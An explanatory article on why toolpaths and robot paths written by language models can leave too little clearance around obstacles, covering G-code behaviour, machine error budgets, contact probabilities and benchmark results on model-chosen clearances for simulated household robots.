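# Why robot and CNC paths written by language models leave too little clearance, and what is done about it

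## How a language model's text becomes machine motion, and what clearance means

A computer numerical control (CNC) machine is a machine tool, such as a mill or a lathe, whose axes a computer moves according to a stored program. Language models can now write programs for these machines and for robots. Each program describes a path through space. A path that misses every obstacle on paper can still cause a collision if it leaves too little room around them, because a real machine never follows its program exactly and the objects around it are never exactly where the drawing shows them.

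### From a drawing to a moving cutter

IEEE's *Computer numerical control* describes the usual process, which starts with a CAD (computer-aided design) model, a three-dimensional description of the finished part. A programmer loads the model into CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software and chooses the operations, cutters and speeds. The software then computes the toolpath, the sequence of positions the cutter should take. A component called the post-processor writes the toolpath as G-code, a plain-text language with an international standard (ISO 6983) and many local dialects.

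The controller, a computer built into the machine, reads the G-code. *Feed drive modelling for the simulation of tool path tracking* (Prévost, Lavernhe and colleagues, 2011) divides what follows into three levels. First, the controller calculates set points, which are the position and velocity each axis should have at each moment, within that axis's limits. The drives then make the motors follow the set points. Finally, the machine's mechanical structure moves the tool relative to the part. Encoders on the axes measure the actual positions, and the controller corrects the motors a thousand or more times a second.

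Four lines show what the text looks like. In this example, earlier lines have set the units to millimetres (G21) and made coordinates absolute (G90), and Z = 0 is the top surface of the part.

```
G00 Z5
G00 X0 Y44.9
G01 Z-2 F100
G01 X80 F300
```

G00 moves the tool to the given point as fast as the machine can, and programmers use it for travel through air. G01 moves the tool straight to the given point at a set feed rate, which the letter F gives in millimetres per minute, and programmers use it for cutting. The first line lifts the tool to 5 mm above the part, and the second carries it over the starting point. The third lowers it 2 mm into the metal at 100 mm per minute. The fourth cuts 80 mm along X, which takes 16 seconds. The fourth line contains no Y. According to the documentation of LinuxCNC, a widely used open-source controller, an axis that a line leaves out keeps its old value,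 so the whole cut runs at Y = 44.9.

G01 moves the tool in a straight line, but the route of a G00 rapid depends on the machine. LinuxCNC moves the axes together on a rapid, so the tool heads straight for its target, with some rounding where the direction changes. On other machines each axis runs at its own top speed until it arrives, and The Pulsar (2025), a tutorial for a small hobby mill, warns that the result need not be a straight diagonal. For example, on a rapid from X0 Y0 to X100 Y40, two equally fast axes run together until both reach 40, and X then finishes alone. A straight line would have passed X = 40 at Y = 16, so the tool is 24 mm away from where a reader of the program might expect it.

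Other settings matter as much. If G91 (relative coordinates) is active instead of G90, G01 Z-1 moves the tool down 1 mm from its current position rather than to Z = −1. A line of G-code defines a path only in combination with the active settings and the origin the operator chose when setting up the part. G-code also doesn't describe obstacles, so the position of a clamp near Y = 50, for example, has to come from the CAM software's model of the workspace or from the programmer.

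### The same chain in a robot

A robot arm has joints instead of a mill's sliding axes, so turning text into motion takes an extra step. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that connects a language model to simulated and real arms. The model writes short pieces of Python that can use calls such as `goto`, which takes an arm, a point in space and three angles, and requests that the arm's grasp point move to that pose. On the two-armed robots, software then solves the inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put the grasp point at that pose, and the joints receive those angles as targets.

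The call specifies the pose of the hand, and the software chooses joint angles to reach it. Those angles determine where the forearm and elbow go, and either can also hit something. In HexaShell, the model can first call a dry run, which reports, without moving the arm, whether the arm can reach the pose, what path it would take and how near it would come to the other arm or to an object the cameras have measured. Plain G-code has no equivalent, so someone has to run the file through a separate simulator.

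### Where the language model comes in

A model can enter either chain at several points, and the point of entry determines what sets the distance to the obstacles.

The most direct way is for the model to write the G-code itself. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) fine-tunes a small open model, StarCoder-3B, to turn a machining task in ordinary English into a program, with automatic checks that send errors back to the model. The model writes every coordinate in such a program. In newer systems, the model writes code that calculates the coordinates. *MillBill* (2026) tests what it calls code-writing agents, in which a model such as GPT-6 Astra reads the CAD files, writes and runs its own geometry code, and returns the resulting G-code. The model may never type the number 44.9, but it wrote the formula that produced it, and an allowance missing from the formula will be missing from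 every line. These agents went wrong mainly in converting coordinates for sideways set-ups of the part and in tool offsets. A wrong tool offset moves the whole cutter towards or away from whatever is next to it.

The second route is robot code, where the model writes a program from ready-made functions for seeing and moving. *CaP-X* (2026) calls such programs code-as-policy. How close the arm passes to an obstacle depends on both the target the model gives and the motion function it uses, since some functions plan a path around obstacles and others move the arm straight to the target.

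Third, the model can name waypoints, and other software moves the machine to them. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, test one such scheme, where the model picks a mobile robot's next point from candidates drawn on the camera image. They also test the fourth route, in which the model writes a program that sets a planner's parameters, such as the speed and the distance to keep from obstacles. *APPLV* (2026) takes a similar approach. A fine-tuned vision-language model adjusts settings that include the velocity limits and the inflation radius (how far the planner enlarges each obstacle before searching for a path), and a classical planner computes the motion. A model used this way sets the clearance as a single number, which the planner applies to every obstacle it knows of.

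Two arrangements fall outside these four. In MillBill's own system, the language model chooses operations, tools and cutting parameters, while ordinary geometric software computes every coordinate. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, so there is no written path to inspect beforehand.

### Clearance, error bound and margin

Suppose the cutter in the four-line program is a cylinder with a 5 mm radius, and a clamp holds the part down somewhere between X = 0 and X = 80, with its near face at Y = 50.0 mm. The cutter's centre travels along Y = 44.9 mm, so the cutter's edge reaches 44.9 + 5.0 = 49.9 mm. This leaves a gap of 0.1 mm to the clamp, about the thickness of a sheet of paper.

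To say this in general one needs the swept volume: all the space that the tool, its holder or the robot occupies at some moment of the move. For a tool that keeps its orientation, Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, writes it as

V = path ⊕ tool = { p + v : p in path, v in tool },

where ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one shape and a point from the other. In words, one places a copy of the tool at every point of the path and takes everything the copies cover. Seen from above, the last line of the example sweeps a strip from Y = 39.9 to Y = 49.9 with rounded ends. Because the route of a rapid move is uncertain, Lee replaces it with the whole box that has the start and the target at opposite corners, and sweeps the tool through that.

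The clearance c of a path is the smallest distance between the swept volume of the commanded path and anything it must not touch. If O is the set of all such obstacles,

c = min ‖a − b‖, over all a in V and b in O.

Clearance is the smallest distance between the machine and any obstacle along the whole path. A path that stays 50 mm from everything for an hour but passes one clamp at 0.1 mm has a clearance of 0.1 mm.

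Distances between surfaces are easy to confuse with distances between centres. The cutter's centre is 5.1 mm from the clamp, but subtracting the cutter's radius leaves much less clearance. *GenerativeMPC* (2026), a controller for a two-armed mobile robot, adds the robot's forward extent to the clearance required at its boundary to get the required distance from the centre of its base. Bae and colleagues also measure from surface to surface, and they take the minimum over the run. Their figure describes the motion the simulated robot carried out, whereas c, as defined above, describes the commanded path, so the two differ when the machine doesn't follow the path exactly.

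The error bound e is the largest distance by which the real machine and scene can differ from the commanded path and the assumed geometry. It includes errors from lagging motors, bending tools and clamps that sit slightly out of place. In the worst case, these errors add up. If the tool can stray 0.1 mm towards the clamp and the clamp can sit 0.2 mm closer than the drawing shows, e is 0.3 mm.

The safety margin ε is the clearance that someone chooses to require of a path. It should be at least the error bound e, which has to be determined for each machine and set-up. In Lee's framework, the user supplies ε in place of a detailed model of the machine's errors. For the clamp, a margin of 2.0 mm means that the cutter's centre may go no further than 50.0 − 5.0 − 2.0 = 43.0 mm, so the Y44.9 in the program would have to be changed to Y43.0 or less.

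These quantities distinguish three cases. The table uses the 2.0 mm margin and an illustrative error bound of 0.3 mm.

| Centre of cutter | Edge of cutter | Clearance | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 45.5 mm | 50.5 mm | none; the cutter overlaps the clamp by 0.5 mm | The path collides as commanded |
| Y = 44.9 mm | 49.9 mm | 0.1 mm | Zero-margin path: collision-free as commanded, but c < e |
| Y = 43.0 mm | 48.0 mm | 2.0 mm | Adequate margin: c ≥ ε ≥ e |

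On a perfect machine, the first path would cause a collision and the second would not. A simulation that moves an ideal tool past an ideal clamp and checks only for overlap would give the same results. A path with clearance between the values in the last two rows, here 0.3 to 2.0 mm, fails the requirement even though no error within the bound would cause a crash.

A path is "zero-margin" if errors of the expected size can use up all its clearance, even when that clearance is greater than zero. Whether a path is zero-margin therefore depends on the machine as well as the program. The path at Y = 44.9 would not be zero-margin on a mill and set-up with a combined error bound of 0.05 mm. A household robot that knows the position of a cup only to within a few millimetres needs far more clearance than such a mill.

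### What counts as an obstacle

Clearance requirements don't apply to the surface the tool is meant to cut. A finishing pass, the last light cut that brings a surface to size, has zero distance to the finished part by design, and a path that stayed 2 mm away would leave 2 mm of excess metal. The obstacles are the clamps and other fixtures, the machine's frame and table, and any part of the workpiece that the current move should not touch.

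Which objects count as obstacles depends on the command. Under Lee's rules, a G01 move may pass through empty space and stock (the raw material still to be cut), but never through a fixture. A G00 move, or rapid, may pass only through empty space, so the stock is also an obstacle.

The holder that grips the cutter can also collide, because it is much wider than the cutter. If the holder in the example has a radius of 20 mm and 30 mm of cutter sticks out below it, then at Y = 44.9 the holder reaches Y = 64.9, directly over the clamp. The tip of the cutter is at Z = −2, so the underside of the holder is at Z = 28. The holder would clear a clamp 20 mm high by 8 mm, but it would hit one 30 mm high, even if the programmer moved the cutter back to Y = 43.0.

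An accuracy score can therefore leave out clearance entirely. *MillBill* grades a program by the share of the part's surface that ends up within 0.1 mm of the design. The GPT-6 Astra agent averaged 94.3 per cent, and MillBill's own system 97.4. The simulation contains no fixtures and does not check the toolpaths for collisions with the holder, so a program could score 100 per cent even if it would drive the cutter through a clamp on a real machine.

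### Where the claim comes from

The claim that language models are prone to zero-margin paths comes from a second paper by Lee, *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (May 2026), which proposed joining a model that writes G-code to a program that checks its paths geometrically. To justify building a margin into the check, Lee cited a "critical vulnerability" of language models in physical control: "their tendency to generate trajectories with zero-margin tolerances". Lee wrote that a model may produce a valid toolpath that clears an obstacle by a fraction of a millimetre, and that servo error, a wobbling spindle or a bending tool can then cause a collision. The paper reports no measurement of this tendency.

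Lee makes a separate claim a few pages earlier, that a model with no description of the workspace often writes G-code as if there were no obstacles. That would mostly produce paths of the first kind in the table, which collide as commanded, and an ordinary collision check would catch them. The zero-margin claim concerns paths that avoid the clamp, but too narrowly. If the claim is only that a model may write such a path, a single example would establish it. To show that models tend to write them, one would have to collect many collision-free paths, measure the clearance of each and compare it with the error bound of the machine that is to run it.

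## Why a path with almost no clearance fails on a real machine

The cutter running along Y = 44.9 mm clears the clamp by 0.1 mm, so whether it hits depends on errors that aren't in the program. Lee names three (servo error, spindle runout and tool bending) but doesn't give their sizes. Some errors are a small fraction of 0.1 mm on a slow cut, and others are a hundred times larger than the gap.

The clearance lost to a position error depends on the error's direction as well as its size. An error along the path makes the tool early or late but leaves it on a line that is clear of the clamp. Only the sideways part of an error, towards the clamp, reduces clearance.

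### Lag in the drives

In the usual kind of position control, the controller drives each axis at a speed proportional to its distance from the set point. A moving axis therefore has to trail behind its set point, by a distance known as the following error:

following error = speed / Kv

Kv is the position loop gain, the speed commanded per millimetre of error. Pandilov (2020), in *Optimizing the Contouring Accuracy of CNC Milling Machine with Double Ball Bar*, tested a mill whose manufacturer had set Kv to 28.3 per second. On that machine, the cut past the clamp at 300 mm/min (5 mm per second) would lag by 5 / 28.3 = 0.18 mm. This lag is larger than the whole clearance but does no harm, because it is along X, the direction of the cut. Many drives also use feed-forward, an extra command calculated from the intended motion. According to Power & Motion's *Feed-Forward Compensates for Servo Loop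 Errors* (2018), a well-tuned feed-forward controller can remove the lag at constant speed.

Lag does turn sideways on a diagonal if the two axes have different gains, because one then trails further than the other. On a 45° line at speed v, the tool runs off to one side by

(v / 2) × (1/Ky − 1/Kx),

which comes to 0.042 mm at 600 mm/min with gains of 30 and 24. It also turns sideways on a curve. When both axes trail their set points around a circle of radius R, the tool traces a slightly smaller circle, and the loss of radius is roughly (following error)² / 2R.

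Real machines have larger errors than this formula predicts. Pandilov used a ball bar, a sensing link between spindle and table that records how far their separation departs from the programmed radius. For a 150 mm circle at 600 mm/min, the formula gives an error of 0.4 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) at the factory gain. The measured errors were 20 and 22 µm in the two directions of travel. Pandilov attributes such gaps to effects the formula omits, including play in the drives and sticking. Raising the gain to 100 halved the error, but raising it further didn't help. With a 20 per cent mismatch between the axes at a gain of 30, the errors were 39 and 53 µm.

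Small, fast circles are harder to follow accurately. In *Improving the Contouring Accuracy of High Speed Cutting CNC Linear Motor Milling*, Pandilov (2022) ran a 10 mm circle at 5 metres per minute. The tool ran 30 to 36 µm inside the commanded path at the lowest gain and 2 to 6 µm inside at the best gain. Both tests ran without cutting, so they don't measure bending. They indicate a sideways servo error of a few hundredths of a millimetre for a reasonably adjusted mill.

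### Rounded corners

LinuxCNC's *User Concepts* says that "a G-code program can never be fully obeyed" because a machine can't change speed or direction instantly. At a corner, the controller can either stop exactly on the programmed point or keep moving and round the corner off. The G61 command makes the machine visit every point exactly. G64 P0.05 allows rounding but keeps the tool within 0.05 mm of the path when the program is in millimetres. Plain G64, LinuxCNC's default, sets no limit, and Tormach's *Set Blended Path Control Mode (G64)* explains that the controller then holds its speed however far the tool strays from the path.

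A simple model gives the size of the effect at a right angle. Suppose one axis slows at a constant rate A as the corner approaches, while the other speeds up at the same rate over the same time. From speed F, the first axis needs a distance d = F² / 2A to stop. The tool leaves the first line at a distance d before the corner, joins the second line at a distance d after it, and passes the corner itself about 0.35 d to the inside. With A = 500 mm/s², a modest figure for a small mill, this gives:

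| Speed | Rounding starts before the corner | Tool misses the corner by |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm/min | 0.025 mm | 0.009 mm |
| 3,000 mm/min | 2.5 mm | 0.9 mm |
| 10,000 mm/min | 28 mm | 10 mm |

The error grows with the square of the speed, so rounding too small to notice on a slow cut can reach 10 mm on a rapid move. The LinuxCNC documentation tells programmers to leave enough distance on rapid clearance moves to allow for their machine's acceleration limit.

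Rounding always cuts towards the inside of the turn. When a path bends around an obstacle, the obstacle is on the inside, but whether rounding is dangerous depends on the shape of the detour.

Suppose a cutter with a 5 mm radius has to go around the square corner of a clamp, 0.1 mm from each face. Its centre runs 5.1 mm from the first face until it is 5.1 mm beyond the end of the clamp, then turns 90° and runs 5.1 mm from the next face. At the turn, the centre is 5.1 × √2 = 7.2 mm from the clamp's corner, so the gap is 2.2 mm instead of 0.1 mm. This leaves some room for the machine to round the turn. As long as rounding starts no more than 5.1 mm before the turn, the cutter stays at least 0.1 mm from the clamp. The mill in the table meets this condition up to about 4,300 mm/min. On the 10,000 mm/min rapid, rounding starts while the cutter's centre is still alongside the clamp, and the rounded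 path passes through the clamp.

The shortest path with the same clearance has no such reserve. It follows an arc of radius 5.1 mm around the clamp's corner, with a gap of 0.1 mm all the way, so any inward error directly reduces the clearance. With the factory gain from Pandilov's first test and no feed-forward, lag shrinks the arc by only 0.003 mm at 300 mm/min but by the full 0.1 mm at about 1,700 mm/min. Two paths with the same programmed clearance can therefore tolerate very different speeds, and the shorter path tolerates less.

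### Rapid moves that are not straight

When two equally fast axes move independently during a rapid, the tool deviates from the straight line by up to b(a − b) / √(a² + b²), where a and b are the distances the axes travel and a is the longer. In the earlier example, from X0 Y0 to X100 Y40, this is 22 mm. The deviation is zero if only one axis moves or if both travel equally far.

Modern Machine Shop's *Key CNC Concept #3* says most controls move the axes independently in this way, and urges care around obstructions. But on the control in Beckhoff's *Rapid traverse (G00)*, all axes start and finish together, and Hurco's *G Code Table* lists the choice between the two behaviours as a setting that defaults to the straight path. The programmer may also get no warning on screen. Siemens' *NX Machine tool makes rapids into doglegs that are not seen in NX* says the company's CAM software shows the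 direct line because it can't predict what the machine will do.

A 22 mm deviation does not belong in an error budget with servo lag, because it is the same every time and no sensible margin would cover it. The programmer can either find out how the control behaves or keep the whole box between start and target clear, as Lee's method requires.

### Runout and bending

Runout means that the cutter spins slightly off centre. *Precision micro-milling process*, a review, describes it as the sum of the offsets of the spindle, tool holder and tool from the ideal axis. If the cutter's centre is 0.01 mm off, its edge reaches 0.01 mm beyond its radius in every sideways direction once per turn. *Tool Run-Out Measurement in Micro Milling* notes that runout has little influence on conventional milling because the cutter is so much larger. Runout can still matter for clearance, which depends on the size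 of the offset relative to the gap. An offset of 0.02 mm is trivial next to a 10 mm cutter but takes up a fifth of a 0.1 mm clearance.

Bending comes from the cutting force. A cutter held at one end behaves roughly like a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other, and its tip moves by

δ = F L³ / (3 E I), with I = π D⁴ / 64,

where F is the sideways force, L the length sticking out of the holder, D the diameter and E the stiffness of the material. For a 10 mm high-speed steel cutter with 30 mm sticking out, E is about 210,000 N/mm², and a force of 200 N moves the tip by 0.017 mm. A carbide cutter, nearly three times as stiff, moves 0.006 mm. These figures treat the cutter as a solid rod. The grooves in a real one make it weaker, so it bends more.

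The length of cutter sticking out matters most, because bending grows with the cube of that length. Doubling it to 60 mm makes the steel cutter bend eight times as far, to 0.14 mm, which is enough by itself to close the gap to the clamp. The direction of bending depends on where the metal is and how the teeth meet it, and metal on the side away from the clamp can push the cutter towards the clamp. A rapid move through air involves no cutting force, so it does not bend the cutter in this way.

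### Heat, and where things really are

Steel grows by about 0.012 mm per metre for each degree Celsius, so a half-metre steel section of a machine that warms by 5 degrees grows by 0.03 mm. The direction of growth depends on how the machine is built. Egaña, Mutilba and colleagues simulated a large mill in *A Novel Methodology for Measuring Ambient Thermal Effects on Machine Tools* (2024) and found that warming brought the tool and table closer together, which would reduce a holder's height above a clamp. They also measured the real machine at a nearly steady 23.5 °C and found position errors of up to 0.1 mm either way, a figure that includes all of the machine's geometric errors, not just those caused by heat. They cite an estimate that heat from the workshop and from cutting can account for up to 75 per cent of a machine's geometric error.

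Manufacturers can correct for much of this. In *A Regularized Regression Thermal Error Modeling Method for CNC Machine Tools*, Wei, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran 46 tests of at least six hours each on one machining centre over a year. The thermal error grew with spindle speed. A correction calculated from temperature sensor readings kept the error to about 3 µm in each axis, but the error later drifted out of tolerance again.

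All of these errors concern the machine, but the program also relies on the positions of the part's origin and the clamp. An operator usually finds the origin by touching the part with a probe or edge finder, which can locate it to a few hundredths of a millimetre. The clamp only has to hold the part, so someone bolting it down by hand has no reason to place it to a tenth of a millimetre, and often nobody measures where it ended up. An error in its position puts it directly closer to the tool or farther away than the program assumes.

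### Robots

The same kinds of error are larger on a robot arm, because a small angular error at a joint causes a position error that grows with reach. If the shoulder's zero position is wrong by 0.1°, a hand 800 mm away is off by 1.4 mm. An arm that replays positions someone has physically shown it is largely unaffected, because it repeats the same error each time and the effect cancels. The error does not cancel when the arm receives coordinates from a program, including one written by a language model.

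Cameras add their own error. If the software has the camera's angle wrong by half a degree, an object 800 mm away appears 7 mm from its true place, even before any error in measuring its distance. Unlike servo lag on a straight move, this error can point in any direction, and it shifts the apparent positions of the obstacle and the target together.

Robot controllers round corners too, sometimes by a large distance. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Blending* gives a default limit of 50 per cent of the length of the path segment, which the programmer can raise to 99 per cent. On ABB robots, a setting of z100 allows the arm to leave the programmed route within 100 mm of a point, as a reply in the user-forum thread *First Robot Path* explains. If the rounded corner has the same shape as in the mill model, the arm passes about 35 mm inside a right-angled turn. The controller may also shrink the zone automatically.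 *Zone property of a Move-command* explains that a zone never exceeds half the distance to the neighbouring target, so 50 mm zones on points 50 mm apart shrink to 25 mm. The robot's hand may therefore never reach a waypoint that a programmer placed carefully beside an obstacle.

### An error budget for the clamp

The error budget below is for the straight cut at Y = 44.9, on a mid-sized mill at 300 mm/min. It omits the corner and rapid errors because the cut has no corner beside the clamp and is not a rapid. Each figure is the most that one source of error could reduce the gap between the cutter and the clamp.

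| Source | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Servo error | 0.02 mm | Pandilov's first test, at the factory gain |
| Runout | 0.01 mm | Assumed |
| Tool bending | 0.02 mm | Steel cutter, 30 mm long, 200 N |
| Heat | 0.03 mm | Half a metre of steel, 5 °C warmer |
| Work offset | 0.02 mm | Assumed |
| Clamp position | 0.20 mm | Assumed, clamp placed by hand |
| **Worst case (sum)** | **0.30 mm** | |
| **Root-sum-square** | **0.21 mm** | |

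The worst case adds the error limits, assuming that every error reaches its limit in the direction of the clamp at once. This gives the error bound e of 0.3 mm used in the previous section. Root-sum-square takes the square root of the sum of the squared limits, because independent errors seldom all reach their limits in the same direction. Egaña and colleagues combine the uncertainties of their measuring method this way, but restrict the rule to uncorrelated errors. The total error will probably stay within the root-sum-square result, but it can exceed it. Errors can also share a cause. For example, if an operator sets the work offset on a cold morning, the machine may drift in the same direction for the rest of the day as it warms.

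The three errors Lee names add up to only 0.05 mm here, half the available gap, so on this slow cut with a short tool they would not cause a collision by themselves. Heat and the work offset bring the total to 0.10 mm, just enough to touch. The clamp's position accounts for the other two thirds of the error budget. Lee is right that such a path is unsafe, but in this example the main reason is that nobody knows exactly where the clamp is.

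Probing the clamp to within 0.05 mm would reduce the worst-case error to 0.15 mm and the root-sum-square to 0.07 mm. Halving all five other errors instead would leave 0.25 mm and 0.20 mm. After probing, the path's 0.1 mm of clearance would be enough for the root-sum-square but too little for the worst case. Someone who needs a guarantee has to use the worst-case figure, but a workshop that can accept an occasional damaged clamp might reasonably use the root-sum-square, provided the errors are independent.

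### The chance of contact, on one pass and on many

A probability shows how quickly a little extra clearance helps. Suppose the total sideways error on a pass follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 mm, so that the worst-case figure of 0.3 mm lies three standard deviations out. Contact happens when the error towards the clamp exceeds the clearance c, and its probability is

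P = 1 − Φ(c / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Errors away from the clamp do no harm, so only one tail counts.

| Clearance | Chance of contact per pass |
|---|---|
| 0 mm | 50% |
| 0.1 mm | 16% |
| 0.2 mm | 2.3% |
| 0.3 mm | 0.13% |

Moving the path 0.2 mm further away cuts the risk by a factor of more than 100. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If the cutter sits 0.1 mm too close on average, a clearance of 0.3 mm behaves like one of 0.2 mm, and the chance of a crash rises from 0.13 to 2.3 per cent. At a clearance of 2.0 mm, the formula's result is too small to be useful, because a crash would come from an error the formula doesn't cover, such as the wrong tool or a clamp on the wrong side.

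Most of the error in this budget stays the same from one pass to the next, so the 16 per cent chance of contact doesn't compound over a batch of parts as it would if the errors were independent. A clamp that sits 0.15 mm too close stays there until someone moves it. If each pass drew a fresh error, the chance of at least one contact in ten passes would be 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the whole error were a fixed offset, the chance would still be 16 per cent, because once the first pass cleared, the rest would too. The risk returns with each new set-up, so one would expect a collision in about 16 of 100 set-ups.

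On real jobs, some errors stay the same from run to run and others change. A clean first pass is good evidence that the clamp and work offset leave enough clearance, but it reveals little about errors that change later, as when the spindle warms up or a blunt cutter needs more force and bends further. If the operator has to undo the clamp to load the next part, the clamp's position may also change each time. A path that has worked fifty times in one set-up may therefore have worked only because that set-up happened to leave enough clearance.

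### How small a change is enough

A work offset is a number stored in the controller that places the program's origin on the machine. If it is wrong by 0.2 mm in Y, every cut shifts by 0.2 mm while the clamp stays bolted to the table. Even with no other error, a shift towards the clamp makes the path at Y = 44.9 overlap it by 0.1 mm, while the path at Y = 43.0 still clears it by 1.8 mm. A mistyped digit or a metal chip caught under the part when the operator set the origin could cause the shift. The program file stays the same, so comparing it with an approved copy would not reveal the error.

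A mistake in the recorded position of the obstacle has the same effect. In the system Lee proposes, dimensions from a CAD file go into both the language model's prompt and the program that checks its path. If that file places the clamp 0.5 mm too far away, the model plans around the wrong position, and the checker can't catch the error because it uses the same position to approve the path. Lee's example margin of 2.0 mm would be large enough to cover the error.

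The same arithmetic applies if someone makes the change on purpose. For a path with 0.1 mm of clearance, a change of a few tenths of a millimetre is enough to cause a collision, and it would be hard to tell from ordinary variation between set-ups. With 2.0 mm of clearance, the change has to be so large that a routine probe measurement or a test part is likely to reveal it. This follows from the geometry and does not show how often such tampering occurs. A margin also does not protect against a gross change, whether accidental or deliberate. CIMCO's *Select G-Code Definitions (Expanded)* warns that a wrong offset can crash a machine on a rapid move before the operator can reach the emergency stop, and advises reducing the rapid speed the first time a program runs.

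## What has been measured about clearance in paths written by models

Few tests of model-written paths measure the clearances in Lee's claim. Most record something simpler, such as whether the machine hit anything or whether the program lacks a safety command. In a collision count, a path that misses by 0.1 mm scores the same as one that misses by 50 mm. The most complete published set of distances comes from simulated household robots.

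### Household robots, measured in metres

In October 2026 Bae and colleagues released OSMA-Bench, which tests whether a robot leaves more room around a baby than around a bin. A simulated robot with a base 0.6 m square crosses a kitchen, for example from the fridge to the sink, with an obstacle near its route. The 18 obstacles are living (such as a crawling baby or a dog), fragile (such as a vase or a glass of wine) or robust (such as a bin or a wooden crate). For each combination of five kitchens and seven routes, every obstacle is placed in the same spot. This makes 625 scenarios, excluding those in which the obstacle would also be the destination.

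Eight vision-language models each controlled the robot in two ways. In code generation, the model's program sets a clearance and a speed for each obstacle, and the classical search algorithm A* then finds the shortest path that keeps those clearances. In waypoint selection, the model picks numbered points on an overhead picture without setting a clearance. Four vision-language-action models controlled the robot directly. All twelve were compact open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, so the results don't cover frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra.

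| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Share of those without contact | Caution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 52.5–99.7% | 94.9–99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| Waypoint selection | 47.8–96.2% | 77.8–89.5% | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Vision-language-action | 28.1–69.2% | 40.6–57.8% | −0.60 to −0.26 |

The caution score, which Bae and colleagues call the Semantic Sensitivity Index, measures whether the robot moves more carefully around more vulnerable things. It uses seven features of the motion: the minimum clearance, and the average and peak speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), with these last six divided by the distance to the obstacle. For each kitchen and route, the three groups are compared in pairs, and the result is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. The average of these results can range from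 −1 to 1, and a robot that ignored what the obstacle was would average zero. The negative scores of the vision-language-action models are based on only 6 of the 35 combinations of kitchen and route, because the four models seldom all finished the same scenarios without contact.

A robot can get a good caution score without leaving enough clearance. One that passed bins at 1 mm, vases at 2 mm and babies at 3 mm would get a full clearance score, while one that stayed exactly 2 m from everything would get no credit. For zero-margin paths, the distances matter more. Bae and colleagues report these distances for two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B, writing code in several ways. Each cell below shows the average clearance that Qwen3.5-9B requested, then the average the robot kept.

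| Version | Living | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.47 → 0.44 m | 0.12 → 0.48 m | 0.34 → 0.35 m |
| With safety prompt | 0.59 → 0.50 m | 0.21 → 0.51 m | 0.37 → 0.36 m |
| Clearance chosen first | 0.52 → 0.46 m | 0.37 → 0.55 m | 0.31 → 0.32 m |
| Clearance, then speed | 0.51 → 0.41 m | 0.36 → 0.54 m | 0.29 → 0.31 m |

On average, the robot kept between a third and half a metre from the obstacle, which is well above zero even after allowing a generous 0.1 m for error. But the averages cover only scenarios that every version finished without contact, and they don't show how small the clearance was in the closest runs.

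The clearances the model requested support Lee's claim more strongly. In the original program, the requested clearance averaged 0.12 m around fragile objects, less than half the average around bins and boxes. The average was low because the model often set no clearance for fragile objects, and the system counts a missing value as zero. A request of zero still produces a path that misses the object, because the planner enlarges every obstacle by 0.43 m, half the diagonal of the robot's base, before searching for a path. Four of the six fragile objects also stood on tables, which the planner avoids anyway, so the robot stayed about 0.6 m from those objects whatever clearance the model requested.

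### Safety prompts and a separate clearance step

The safety prompt in the table told Qwen3.5-9B to choose values for each obstacle separately and to consider how likely and how harmful a collision would be. With this prompt, the model requested 12 cm more clearance around living things, and the robot kept 6 cm more. The caution score rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the share of runs that reached the goal without contact hardly changed.

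The smaller Qwen3.5-4B responded more strongly to the same prompt. The clearance it specified around living things rose from 0.49 to 0.77 m, and the executed clearance rose from 0.45 to 0.59 m, but the share of runs that reached the goal without contact fell from 93.0 to 73.6 per cent. Bae and colleagues attribute this fall to the very low speeds the model also specified, which left the robot too little time.

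Prompts did not help the vision-language-action models. One prompt named the obstacle and told the robot to slow to half speed and keep a wider distance. Compared with a prompt that only named the destination, it reduced the best model's contact-free successes from 38.7 to 34.7 per cent and another model's from 20.6 to 5.6 per cent.

Qwen3.5-9B chose sensible clearances when asked only for a clearance and a speed, with no program to write. Its values ranked the three groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, against 0.45 for the values in its programs. Bae and colleagues therefore split the task into two queries, one for the values and one for the program, and the software put the values into the program. The average clearance requested for fragile objects rose from 0.12 to 0.37 m. Contact-free successes rose from 98.6 to 100 per cent of the 625 scenarios, a gain of only nine scenarios in a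 single run of the benchmark. The caution score barely moved, from 0.38 to 0.39.

One reason was that the requested speeds never took effect. In 65 per cent of scenarios, the original program put the slow zone around the wrong object. In nearly all the others, it chose the right obstacle but made the zone too small. The zone's radius averaged 30 cm, while the clearance averaged about 40 cm. The robot's centre also had to stay outside the clearance by roughly half the robot's width, so it never entered the zone. In another version, the model chose the clearance first, then chose the speed and zone size knowing that value, and the software enlarged any zone that was still too small. Near living things, the average ratio of speed to distance halved, and the caution score rose to 0.58. However, 22 runs failed, 17 by running out of time and five by touching the obstacle. All 22 were beside living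 obstacles and had a requested speed of 20 per cent of normal or less.

None of this made the executed clearance follow the request closely. In the last version, the requested clearances put the three groups in the right order in 34 of the 35 combinations of kitchen and route, but the executed clearances did so in only one. Objects on tables caused most of the mismatch. Without them, the executed order was right in 62 per cent of combinations. The robot kept at least the requested distance in only 56 per cent of runs, which is more worrying for safety because anyone who relied on the number in the program would have overestimated the real gap in the rest.

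### Contact and near misses

When the same eight models picked waypoints, between 10 and 22 per cent of their successful runs involved contact, compared with at most about 5 per cent when they wrote code. RoboBrain2.5-8B, for example, completed 94.3 per cent of scenarios without contact by writing code and 71.0 per cent by picking waypoints. Bae and colleagues suspect that stating a clearance as a number helps, because a model picking waypoints can express clearance only through the points it picks. But the comparison doesn't show whether this is the cause, because the code-writing version also has A* to steer around obstacles.

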